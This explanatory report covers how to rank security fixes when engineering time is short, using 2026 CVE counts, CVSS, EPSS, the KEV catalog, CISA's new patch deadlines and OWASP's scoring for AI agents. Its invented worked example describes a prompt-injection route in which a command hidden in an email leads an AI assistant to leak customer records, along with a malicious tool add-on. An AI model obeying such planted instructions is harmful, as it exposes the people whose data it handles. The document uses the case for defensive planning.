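# Which safety weakness to fix first when engineering time is limited

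## What has to be ranked, and why can it not all be fixed at once?

Prioritising safety fixes means deciding which known flaw in a system to repair first when there is not enough time to repair them all. Software security teams face this problem every month when vendors release patches, and reliability engineers face it when they decide which part of a plant to make safer. Teams that deploy AI systems now face it too. An assistant built on a language model may read email, search a customer database and call outside tools, and its operators typically rely on several safeguards that each work only part of the time. They know of more gaps than they can close, and many of the available repairs only narrow a gap.

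### The terms

A *weakness* is a flaw or gap that makes harm more likely. It may be in code (a web server that runs commands from strangers), in configuration (a database that every employee can read) or in a model's behaviour (a chatbot that follows instructions hidden in a document it is summarising).

A *partial control* is a safeguard that stops some harmful attempts and misses others, as a spam filter does. Its most important number is its failure chance, the share of harmful attempts reaching the control that get past it. A *fix* is engineering work that lowers this chance, usually without bringing it to zero. In ordinary software, a patch often closes a flaw permanently on every machine that installs it. Training a model to refuse a type of request is seldom as complete or permanent, so a team has to estimate both how far the failure chance will fall and how long the work will take.

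Serious harm usually requires several things to go wrong. A *route* is a sequence of steps that leads to the harm if every step succeeds. For example, a burglar who has to get over a wall, past a dog and through a locked door is on a route with three steps, and any one of those obstacles can stop him. Most systems have more than one route to the same harm, and a single control may apply to several of them.

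*Risk* is the chance of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. A 2% chance per year of a leak that would cost $500,000 is a risk of $10,000 a year, and so is a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost $10 million. The two risks are equal by this definition, but a small company that could survive only the first leak has good reason to worry more about the second. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after a team finishes the fixes it chose.

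### The shortage in 2026

Software flaws have the best public count of any weakness, because a disclosed flaw normally receives an identifier, known as a CVE, from an international programme. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Register that the 2026 CVE total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total.

The exact count varies by source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs that afternoon and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the CVE Program's records, add up to 47,801 for 2025 and 106,057 for the first eleven months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November.

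Changes in how organizations issue CVEs distort such series. In 2024, for example, the Linux project began issuing CVEs for thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. That practice had already raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain the jump in 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the jump to people searching code with AI tools, Cornelißen reports. Forecasters had considered an increase this large possible but unlikely. Early in the year, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 60,000 CVEs for 2026 and put the chance of more than 118,000 at 10%, Computer Weekly reported. By 5 December, the count in Epoch AI's data was 109,348.

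Looking only at severe flaws does not help much. Epoch AI sorts the records by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, and about 53,500 of those from January to November 2026 fall in the top two bands, "high" and "critical". That is more than the total number of CVEs in 2025.

The people who install Microsoft's monthly patches face the same flow. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) gives about 900 flaws for September 2026 and 1,093 for November, which took the year's total past 5,160. A year earlier, the company averaged around 100 patches a month, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). October was the record month, with 1,413 flaws according to *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports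 that October alone exceeded all of 2020, previously Microsoft's heaviest year, when the company patched 1,261. The same article notes that corporate teams often have to test each update before they install it, since a patch can break other software.

No single team has to deal with all 100,000 flaws, because each team runs only some of the affected products. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, whose headline forecast held only until September, advises system owners to plan around the spread of vulnerable products, which drives the workload more than the number of bugs does. Attackers also use only a small share of the flaws. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti pointed out to Krebs that against some 95,000 CVEs for the year, the US government had added only 217 entries to its KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have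 already exploited. VulnCheck's broader list has 1,363 entries for 2026, or about 1.4% of the year's CVEs. A team could therefore postpone most fixes if it knew which flaws could wait.

Repair has not kept pace with discovery. One public record of the gap comes from Project Glasswing, a programme in which the AI company Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the findings to open-source projects itself, and keeps a public tally. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, went through the figures for early November:

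| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found in open-source software | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and has confirmed findings that it has not yet had the capacity to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting 217 fixes and just 15 new ones since September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. Cornelißen shows that the 217 leaves out patches that maintainers released but the tally does not list as fixes, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The 629 is the better figure, and it is fairer to compare it with the 5,087 flaws that maintainers have been told about, but that still means they have patched only about one in eight.

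Companies that run the software are also behind on fixes. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are the most urgent to fix, and official patching deadlines for the worst of them can be as short as three days. Yet Moody's estimates that the median time to patch an exploited flaw is 87 days, according to Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed just 26% of the KEV flaws detected on their systems. Data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms look worse still, with between 86% and 97% of open critical and high flaws at least 90 days old, according to Zorz (2026) in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*. That range exaggerates how slow the firms are, because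 flaws that are fixed quickly drop out of the count while neglected ones stay in it.

More staff would ease the shortage. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's model had found, but few teams can do that. A team that deploys an AI assistant has ordinary software flaws to fix as well as weaknesses in the model's behaviour, many of which never receive a CVE. The same engineers may have to fix both.

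### Three rules for choosing

A team can estimate how much each possible fix would reduce the total risk and start with the one that reduces it most. This ranking is based directly on what the team cares about, but it requires the probability that each control fails, both before and after the fix, and often nobody has measured those probabilities.

A team can also choose what to fix by mapping every known route to the harm, then strengthening a set of controls that includes at least one on each route. The map requires no probabilities, which helps when they would be guesses. But strengthening a partial control makes a route harder without blocking it, and estimating how much harder again requires numbers.

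The simplest rule is to do the quickest fix first. Engineers can usually estimate their own hours better than an attacker's chances, and a team that works this way finishes a lot of items. But it may also spend a month on quick repairs that hardly change the risk while a slower, more important one waits.

The rules can lead to the same choice, and a team can combine them, for instance by dividing the risk a fix removes by the engineering time it takes. Applying them to the same small system helps show where their results differ.

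### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs an AI assistant that can look up customer records, and it wants to prevent a leak of those records. All the numbers below are also invented. They are round enough to check by hand and are not evidence of how well real filters or models perform.

The records can leak by three routes:

- *Planted instruction.* An attacker hides a command in an email or web page that the assistant will read. The input filter, which screens incoming text, must miss it; the model must fail to refuse it; and the outbound block, which stops customer data from leaving the company, must let the records through.
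- *Malicious tool.* Someone offers the company an add-on for the assistant that secretly copies data. The staff who review new tools must approve it, and the outbound block must again let the records through.
- *Stolen login.* An attacker takes over an employee's account. The staff login checks must fail, and so must the record permissions, which limit what each account can open.

Each control has one possible fix. The cost is in engineer-weeks, an engineer-week being one engineer's work for one week.

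| Control | Failure chance now | Failure chance after the fix | Engineer-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Model refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Outbound block | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Tool review | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Staff login | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Record permissions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Suppose that attackers make one attempt on each route, and that every leak does the same harm, which counts as one unit. Chance and risk are then the same number. Because every control on a route must fail before the records leak, the chance for the route is the product of the failure chances along it:

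- Planted instruction: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05
- Malicious tool: 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02
- Stolen login: 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

The total risk of a leak is the sum, 0.09, or about one in eleven. The input filter and the outbound block each miss half of what reaches them, but with the model's refusal between them, the three let through only one planted instruction in twenty.

Adding the routes' probabilities only approximates the chance of at least one leak, because it counts a case in which two attempts succeed as two leaks. If the three attempts succeed or fail independently, the exact chance is one minus the chance that all three fail, or 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0876. The sum overstates this by less than 3% and is easier to follow. The approximation is poor when the probabilities are larger. Three routes at 0.5 each would add up to 1.5, which cannot be a probability, while the exact answer is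 0.875.

Multiplying along a route requires a stronger assumption, that the controls fail independently. The 0.2 for the model's refusal has to hold for the attacks that have already got past the input filter. If those attacks are also more likely than others to get past the model, then 0.05 is too low, perhaps by a lot. The example assumes independence for now.

All six fixes would take 25 engineer-weeks, and a team with that much time would have little need to rank them. Together, the fixes would reduce the risk from the three routes to 0.0025, 0.001 and 0.001, leaving a total residual risk of 0.0045, one twentieth of the starting figure.

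### Choosing a set and choosing an order

A team without enough time to fix every weakness has to decide which fixes to make in the time available and which of those to make first. These two decisions are easy to confuse. The set of fixes determines the residual risk at the end, while their order determines how much risk the company carries during the work.

The order of fixes affects average risk even when a single engineer will certainly do both of them. For example, the input filter takes two weeks and the model refusal takes eight, and each halves the risk on the planted-instruction route, so after ten weeks the risk is 0.0125 in either order. If the filter comes first, the risk is 0.05 for two weeks and 0.025 for the next eight, an average of 0.03. If the model refusal comes first, the risk is 0.05 for eight weeks and 0.025 for the next two, an average of 0.045.

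A team with six fixes to consider can choose among 64 sets of them, including doing none, and can complete all six in 720 orders. A patient person could compare all of these. A backlog of 30 fixes has more than a billion sets, so teams with real backlogs tend to need a rule that ranks fixes one at a time.

The two decisions also become one when new weaknesses appear faster than the team can repair the old ones, as in much of the software world in 2026. If higher-priority items keep joining the list, the team never reaches those near the bottom. Its ranking then determines which weaknesses get fixed at all, even if the team meant only to set the order.

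## How do security teams decide which software flaw to patch first?

Software security teams have four widely used public tools for ranking flaws. CVSS rates how much damage an attack through a flaw could do and how easy the attack would be. EPSS estimates how likely someone is to use the flaw in an attack within the next 30 days. The KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. SSVC turns a few facts about a flaw into a decision, such as "fix within 14 days". Researchers can test such rankings against records of later attacks, which is seldom possible for other kinds of safeguard.

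### One flaw, four answers

Suppose the company with the AI assistant lets customers upload documents through a public web page, and the software that converts the documents has a flaw. Anyone who sends the page a specially built request can read the files customers uploaded that day. The attacker needs no login and no mistake by a victim, but cannot change the files or take over the server.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, starts from an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions. For the base score, which is the number people usually mean, the questions cover how the attacker reaches the software, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires a login or an action by a victim, whether the damage spreads to other components, and how far it harms the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. In version 3.1 of the standard, each answer has a numerical weight. The invented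 flaw scores as follows:

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 (over the network) × 0.77 (low difficulty) × 0.85 (no login) × 0.85 (no action by a victim) = 3.887
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of secrecy, no other harm) = 3.595

The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" score. If the attacker could also alter the files and shut down the service, the score would be 9.8.

The decimals make the method look more precise than it is. A difficult attack has a weight of 0.44 and an easy one has 0.77, but this is not evidence that easy attacks are 1.75 times as common. CERT/CC (2022), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, objects that the answers are only rankings, so doing arithmetic with them is unjustified. It adds that the group in charge of CVSS tells people not to rank flaws by the base score alone.

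The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a flaw with a CVE number will be exploited in the next month. As O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* explains, it combines public information about the flaw, such as whether attack code is available, with signals of attacker activity across the internet. Scores range from 0 to 1 and change daily. Most are very low, so a flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation can rank near the top of the list.

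The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws without ranking them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started it in 2021 and adds a flaw when it has evidence of real attacks. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, a 2026 paper on using activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to rank flaws, reports 1,513 entries in the KEV catalog and 4,599 in VulnCheck's broader list, which includes all of CISA's.

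Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for building decision trees. CERT/CC released its first version in 2019 as an alternative to CVSS. An organisation picks the questions that matter to it, and each combination of answers leads to an action. An earlier CISA tree, which Security Magazine described, had five questions and four outcomes, from "Track" (keep an eye on the flaw) to "Act". CISA's 2026 tree has four yes-or-no questions and ends in a deadline. The invented flaw is on a public page, a script could find and attack such pages automatically, the attacker gains only partial control, and the flaw is not in the KEV catalog. Those answers give a deadline of 14 days.

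The answers change at different times as the flaw's history unfolds. The EPSS figures here are invented like the rest:

| Tool | On the day of disclosure | After someone publishes attack code | After CISA confirms attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| EPSS | 0.3% | 12% | 40% |
| KEV catalog | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| SSVC (CISA's 2026 tree) | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |

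The CVSS base score stays at 7.5 because it doesn't take attackers' behaviour into account. If the company moved the upload page to its internal network, the EPSS score and the KEV status would also stay the same, since they describe the flaw and not the company's server. The SSVC deadline would lengthen to 60 days if no attacks had been confirmed and 14 days if they had. An analyst could make a similar adjustment using CVSS's optional environmental score, but that requires someone to assess each system.

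### Coverage and efficiency

A team can turn any of these tools into a patching rule, such as "patch everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher". Researchers judge these rules by their *coverage*, the share of exploited flaws that the team patches, and their *efficiency*, the share of patched flaws that attackers exploited.

Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and attackers will exploit 20 of them. A broad rule selects 500 flaws, including 16 of the 20. Its coverage is 16/20, or 80%, and its efficiency is 16/500, or 3.2%. A narrow rule selects 40 flaws, including 10 of the 20, so its coverage is 50% and its efficiency is 25%. A team that picked flaws at random would have an efficiency of about 2%, no matter how many it patched.

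Which rule is better depends on how much work each patch takes and how much damage a break-in could do. The broad rule catches six more exploited flaws but requires 460 more patches, or about 77 for each additional flaw caught. That is worthwhile if patches install automatically overnight and a break-in could ruin the company. If every patch takes a day of testing, the team cannot keep up with the broad rule and so won't get its 80% coverage.

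### How well the scores predict attacks

The newest figures for EPSS come from Empirical Security, the company that trains the model. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released on 15 June 2026, scores 0.633 on data from 4 May, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The company says the measure rewards the model for placing exploited flaws above harmless ones, which fits a standard statistic called average precision, roughly the ranking's efficiency averaged over all levels of coverage. On that statistic, a random ranking scores the share of flaws that attackers exploit, here about one in forty.

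The new version scores 23% higher, and both versions score far above chance. But Empirical Security, which sells support for EPSS, ran the test and used only one day's data. The score is also an average over the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how many patches a team would save at the point where its time runs out.

A comparison from Brazil comes closer to that practical question. Pinto, in *Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS* (2026), took 31,779 flaws that became public in 2024 and checked which of them were in the KEV catalog by April 2026. There were 156, or about one in 200. Pinto then applied 13 fixed rules to see how many flaws each would select and how many of the 156 would be among them. For EPSS, Pinto used each flaw's first available score, so that later news of attacks would have less influence on the result. These are nine of the rules:

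| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 13,532 | 130 | 83% | 1.0% |
| CVSS 9 or higher | 2,714 | 64 | 41% | 2.4% |
| CVSS 10 | 132 | 7 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| EPSS above 0.05% | 3,740 | 62 | 40% | 1.7% |
| EPSS above 0.1% | 309 | 41 | 26% | 13% |
| EPSS above 0.5% | 44 | 28 | 18% | 64% |
| CVSS 7 or higher *and* EPSS above 0.5% | 36 | 21 | 13% | 58% |
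| CVSS 10 *or* EPSS above 0.5% | 175 | 35 | 22% | 20% |
| CVSS 9 or higher *or* EPSS above 0.5% | 2,739 | 84 | 54% | 3.1% |

EPSS is much better than CVSS for a team that can patch only a few flaws. The 44 flaws with an EPSS score above 0.5% include 28 that attackers exploited, while the 132 with the maximum CVSS score include only 7. The advantage disappears when a team can patch many flaws. A CVSS threshold of 9 catches slightly more exploited flaws than an EPSS threshold of 0.05% and requires about 1,000 fewer patches. EPSS might do better with scores from a few weeks later, when more is known about each flaw. The 2024 scores also come from a version of the model that is now two versions old.

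Pinto concludes that requiring both a high CVSS score and a high EPSS score has little advantage over using EPSS alone. Selecting a flaw if *either* score is high works better. If a team that already patches every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or higher added those with an EPSS score above 0.5%, it would need only 25 more patches, 20 of them for flaws that attackers exploited. Pinto also recommends this combination to teams that cannot manage the CVSS 7 list. That switch would reduce coverage considerably, from 83% to 54%, although Pinto describes the loss as small. The team would miss 72 exploited flaws instead of 26.

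The narrow EPSS rule's 64% efficiency may overstate how well the model predicts attacks. CISA had put 40 of the 156 flaws in the catalog before they received their first EPSS score. Pinto kept them in the test because leaving them out would remove some of the most urgent cases. If some of the 28 successes are among those 40, their scores reflected attacks that were already public.

Shimizu and Hashimoto tested a different combination in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). Their rule selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. According to Pinto, they found this rule much more efficient than CVSS alone, with coverage still high. This does not contradict the Brazilian result, because the two studies measured success differently. Shimizu and Hashimoto used attacks reported by security vendors, so they could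 include the KEV catalog in their rule. Pinto could not include it because its entries were the flaws the rules had to find.

Fixed thresholds also create a practical problem for a team that can handle only a set number of flaws, such as 500. CVSS scores run from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, so only 101 values are possible. Even if Pinto's 31,779 flaws were spread evenly, more than 300 would share each score. The team's cutoff will therefore usually fall within a large group of flaws with the same score, and the order within that group is arbitrary. To show the effect of such ties, *Ties at the Top* (2026) proposes comparing CVSS and EPSS by fixing the number of flaws a team can examine and using only the information available on the day of the decision.

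### What the tests leave out

A good score in these tests means that a rule finds flaws that attackers exploit somewhere, but not necessarily the flaws that would hurt a particular company.

In 2022, CERT/CC criticised how version 2 of EPSS determined whether a flaw had been exploited. As far as it could tell, a flaw counted as exploited only if an intrusion-detection system had recognised an attempted attack on a network whose owner shared data with the security vendors AlienVault or Fortinet. Only about 10% of CVEs had a detection signature, so the other 90% could not count as exploited. CERT/CC guessed that the networks belonged mostly to midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America with ordinary office computers. It advised against relying on EPSS in factories, hospitals or infrastructure, and noted that the model consistently gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices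 even when attackers were known to be exploiting those flaws.

CERT/CC also objected that version 2 of EPSS scored only flaws that already had a CVSS rating in the US government's vulnerability database, and that hardly anyone outside the small team that built the model could see its code or data. It also warned that the donated data might stop coming. CERT/CC was not neutral, since SSVC is its own method, but the critique's author sat on the EPSS working group and suggested using high EPSS scores as an input to SSVC.

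Some of this is out of date. Version 5 scores all of the more than 318,000 published CVEs, including those without a CVSS rating. Empirical Security also reports better calibration, so that among flaws with a score of 5%, for example, closer to 5% are later exploited than before. Much of the industry still depends on a few people, because the company trains the model and provides its infrastructure. The company mentions better data feeds in its announcement but does not name the networks behind them, so a hospital still can't easily tell whether the scores fit its equipment. As CERT/CC advises, an organisation should still count how often EPSS leads it to work on irrelevant flaws and how often it misses ones that mattered.

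EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere, so even a perfectly calibrated score can overstate or understate the risk to a particular organisation. Suppose that EPSS gives a flaw a 10% chance of exploitation in the next month, that 10,000 organisations run the software, and that attackers would reach 200 of them if they exploited it. The average organisation running the software then has a 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, chance of being attacked. Multiplying the cost of a break-in by 10% would overstate its risk by a factor of fifty. For an organisation that attackers particularly want to get into, 0.2% could be far too low.

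Coverage figures also leave out the size of the loss. They give the same weight to a flaw that exposed a test server as to one that exposed a payroll database, and to an attack that another safeguard would have stopped as to one that would have succeeded. The record of attacks is incomplete too. VulnCheck's list is three times as long as CISA's, so some of the patches that Pinto's test counts as wasted effort probably fixed flaws that attackers were using.

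Pinto treats every patch as the same amount of work, but acknowledges that real patches differ in difficulty, testing and coordination. CERT/CC wrote in 2022 that it knew of no good public system for estimating what a flaw would cost to repair. All of these methods also start from a CVE, but misconfigured systems and many weaknesses in a model's behaviour do not have one.

### The US government's new deadlines

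On 10 June 2026, CISA issued *BOD 26-04*, a binding directive on how federal civilian agencies must prioritise security updates. It replaces two older directives, one of which required agencies to rank flaws on internet-facing systems by CVSS. They no longer have to use CVSS at all, Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The deadline now depends on four questions:

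- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed, so that untrusted people can reach it over a network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step, from finding targets to carrying out the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the KEV, automation and control questions for every CVE. An agency therefore has to work out only which of its systems are exposed, though that can be difficult for one that lacks a good inventory. The full set of deadlines is in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, and fits into eight rows:

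| In KEV? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline if partial control | Deadline if total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
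| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

In the forensic check, the security team looks for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. A patch fixes the flaw but seldom removes an attacker who has already used it.

The deadline depends on which of the four danger signs a flaw has, so the number of signs, which some news reports use to explain the deadline, is only a rough guide. A flaw that is exposed and automatable, with no other danger sign, has a 14-day deadline, while one that is automatable and gives total control of an unexposed system has 60 days. If a flaw on an exposed system is automatable and gives total control, the agency has three days to fix it, even if the flaw has no KEV entry and nobody has reported an attack.

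The top row saves the most engineering time. A flaw that allows total control of an internal server can wait for the next major upgrade, however high its CVSS score, as long as it is not in the KEV catalog and attackers cannot automate the attack. Waiting is a considerable risk, because an attacker who has broken into one office computer can reach many systems that the public cannot.

CISA's earlier SSVC tree included questions about how important a system was to the organisation's mission and how an attack would affect public well-being. The 2026 tree has neither, so two equally exposed systems have the same deadline whether they hold lunch menus or medical records. This makes the rule easier to apply to hundreds of thousands of flaws, but companies that copy it have a reason to add a question about what they could lose.

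Agencies had to update their procedures by 9 August, and the deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same date applies to cloud companies that sell to the government, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves their services, made matching rules mandatory. CISA will review the deadlines every year and decide whether to shorten them. Other companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA recommends its approach to any organisation.

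### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

CISA argues that the scheme is workable because few flaws are urgent under it. It analysed one large agency and found that 1% of the agency's flaws fell into the three-day class, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said postponing the low-risk work should free up time for urgent patches.

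These figures come from one agency, and even 1% can be a lot of work. An agency with 50,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have 500 to fix within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. In a LinkedIn post reported by CyberScoop, he doubted that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

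The record of patching elsewhere gives him some support. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, a figure CISA cites, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, more than fourteen times the new three-day limit. The data are not specific to federal agencies, many of which have had binding KEV deadlines since 2021, so they show how far a typical organisation would have to improve rather than how agencies will perform.

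Agencies have missed CISA's deadlines before. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not fully carried out an earlier directive on cloud security settings, which had a June 2025 deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 of them still had not. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply. Changing cloud settings differs from installing patches, but the same limit on CISA's authority applies to both.

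Cybersecurity Dive also points out that a vendor may take longer than three days to produce a patch, and an agency might then have to disconnect a system it depends on. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns companies against treating them as a universal standard. It also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The second criticism is partly unfair, because the most dangerous flaws on exposed systems have a three-day deadline even without a KEV entry. The criticism does apply to flaws that give only partial control, like the one in the upload page. Until CISA learned of the attacks, the company would have 14 days to fix the flaw instead of three.

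CISA was already setting very short deadlines before December. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The number of agencies that met the deadline would be better evidence than a forecast.

### Patching by a list of past attacks

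Two months before the directive, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gave companies a simpler procedure. It advises them to patch everything in the KEV catalog immediately, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. A small team can do this with free data and no analysis of its own. Empirical Security welcomed the advice.

Anthropic leaves the reader to choose the threshold, which is most of the difficulty. In Pinto's data, a threshold of 5% selects 5 flaws and one of 0.05% selects 3,740. A team could instead start at the top of the EPSS ranking and work down until its time runs out, which would at least fit the number of flaws to the time available.

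A more serious objection is that exploitation data lag behind exploitation. A flaw enters the KEV catalog only after an attack has taken place, someone has noticed it and CISA has seen the evidence. EPSS is trained on past attacks, and a flaw's score tends to rise as evidence builds up. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that before CISA listed them, fewer than 20% of KEV flaws had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and 22.4% had no score.

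The 20% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 0.5 is an extremely high threshold. Only five of Pinto's 31,779 flaws had a first score above 0.05, so a flaw can rank near the top with a score far below 0.5. The missing scores matter more, and Pinto found a similar share missing, 40 of 156 (about 26%). However, the two lists make up for some of each other's gaps. Those 40 flaws were in the KEV catalog by the time anyone could look up a score, so a team that followed Anthropic's order would have patched them in the first step.

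Attackers also use some flaws before either list gives a warning, and Anthropic's document explains why there may be more of these. AI models are good at comparing patched software with the unpatched version and using the difference to work out an attack, so an exploit can appear within hours of a patch. When attackers needed weeks, a method that waits for evidence of attacks had more time to work. The tests of EPSS described above mostly cover flaws from 2024, and even the May 2026 data predate much of that year's surge in disclosures, so nobody has yet shown how well EPSS predicts attacks at the new speed.

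On the day a flaw is disclosed, a team can check whether untrusted people can reach the system, whether a script could carry out the attack, and how much control it would give. With an EPSS threshold of 0.5%, Anthropic's two-step order would leave the flaw in the upload page in the queue until someone published attack code, while CISA's tree sets a 14-day deadline from the start. Anthropic separately recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. To meet that target, a team has to know before the exploit appears which of its systems face the internet.

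## How do AI developers rank weaknesses in their own systems?

Some flaws in AI products receive CVEs, though many weaknesses in a model's behaviour never do. In May 2026, Microsoft published three CVEs for critical information leaks in its Copilot assistants, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so users of the cloud service had nothing to install. CVEs suit flaws like these, which one vendor can fix in one product. They are a poor fit for a model's general tendencies, such as obeying text it should only summarise, because these can appear in every product that uses the model.

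AI developers also have no public equivalent of the KEV catalog. Without a record of which model weaknesses attackers have exploited, nobody can test a ranking for coverage and efficiency the way researchers have tested CVSS and EPSS. Even well-meaning outsiders can have trouble reporting the weaknesses they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that AI companies need better channels for reporting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

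Repairs are harder to record, too. An administrator who installs a patch can check the version number and close the ticket, but a team that retrains a model or a filter has to attack it many times to find out how often it still fails. If the input filter in the worked example improves from missing half of the planted instructions to missing a quarter, the weakness is still there, and a list that marks each item "open" or "fixed" can't record the improvement.

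### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The method assumes that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

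- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors describes a property of the agent and scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown how to use it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

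The planted instruction from the worked example can serve as a test case. Suppose that the assistant reads incoming email automatically, so the attacker needs no login and no click from an employee, and that the only harm is the loss of confidential records. Those are essentially the answers that gave the upload page a 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. AIVSS requires version 4.0, which gives them 8.7. The factor scores below are as invented as the assistant:

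| Factor | The company's assistant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Looks up records without approval | 1 |
| Tools | A few approved tools with limited rights | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Plain-language text triggers actions | 1 |
| Context | Uses some outside information to decide | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | Varies within limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Incomplete logs | 0.5 |
| Memory | Lasts for one session | 0.5 |
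| Changing identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | 0 |

The factors add up to 4.5. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.57, which raises the score to 9.27. The company has only partial safeguards, so the final score is 9.27 × 0.83 = 7.7, or "high".

This tells the company that the weakness is serious, but gives almost no help in choosing among the repairs:

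| Fix | Chance of a leak by this route | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 7.7 |
| Input filter | 0.025 | 7.7 |
| Model refusal | 0.025 | 7.7 |
| Outbound block | 0.01 | 7.7 |
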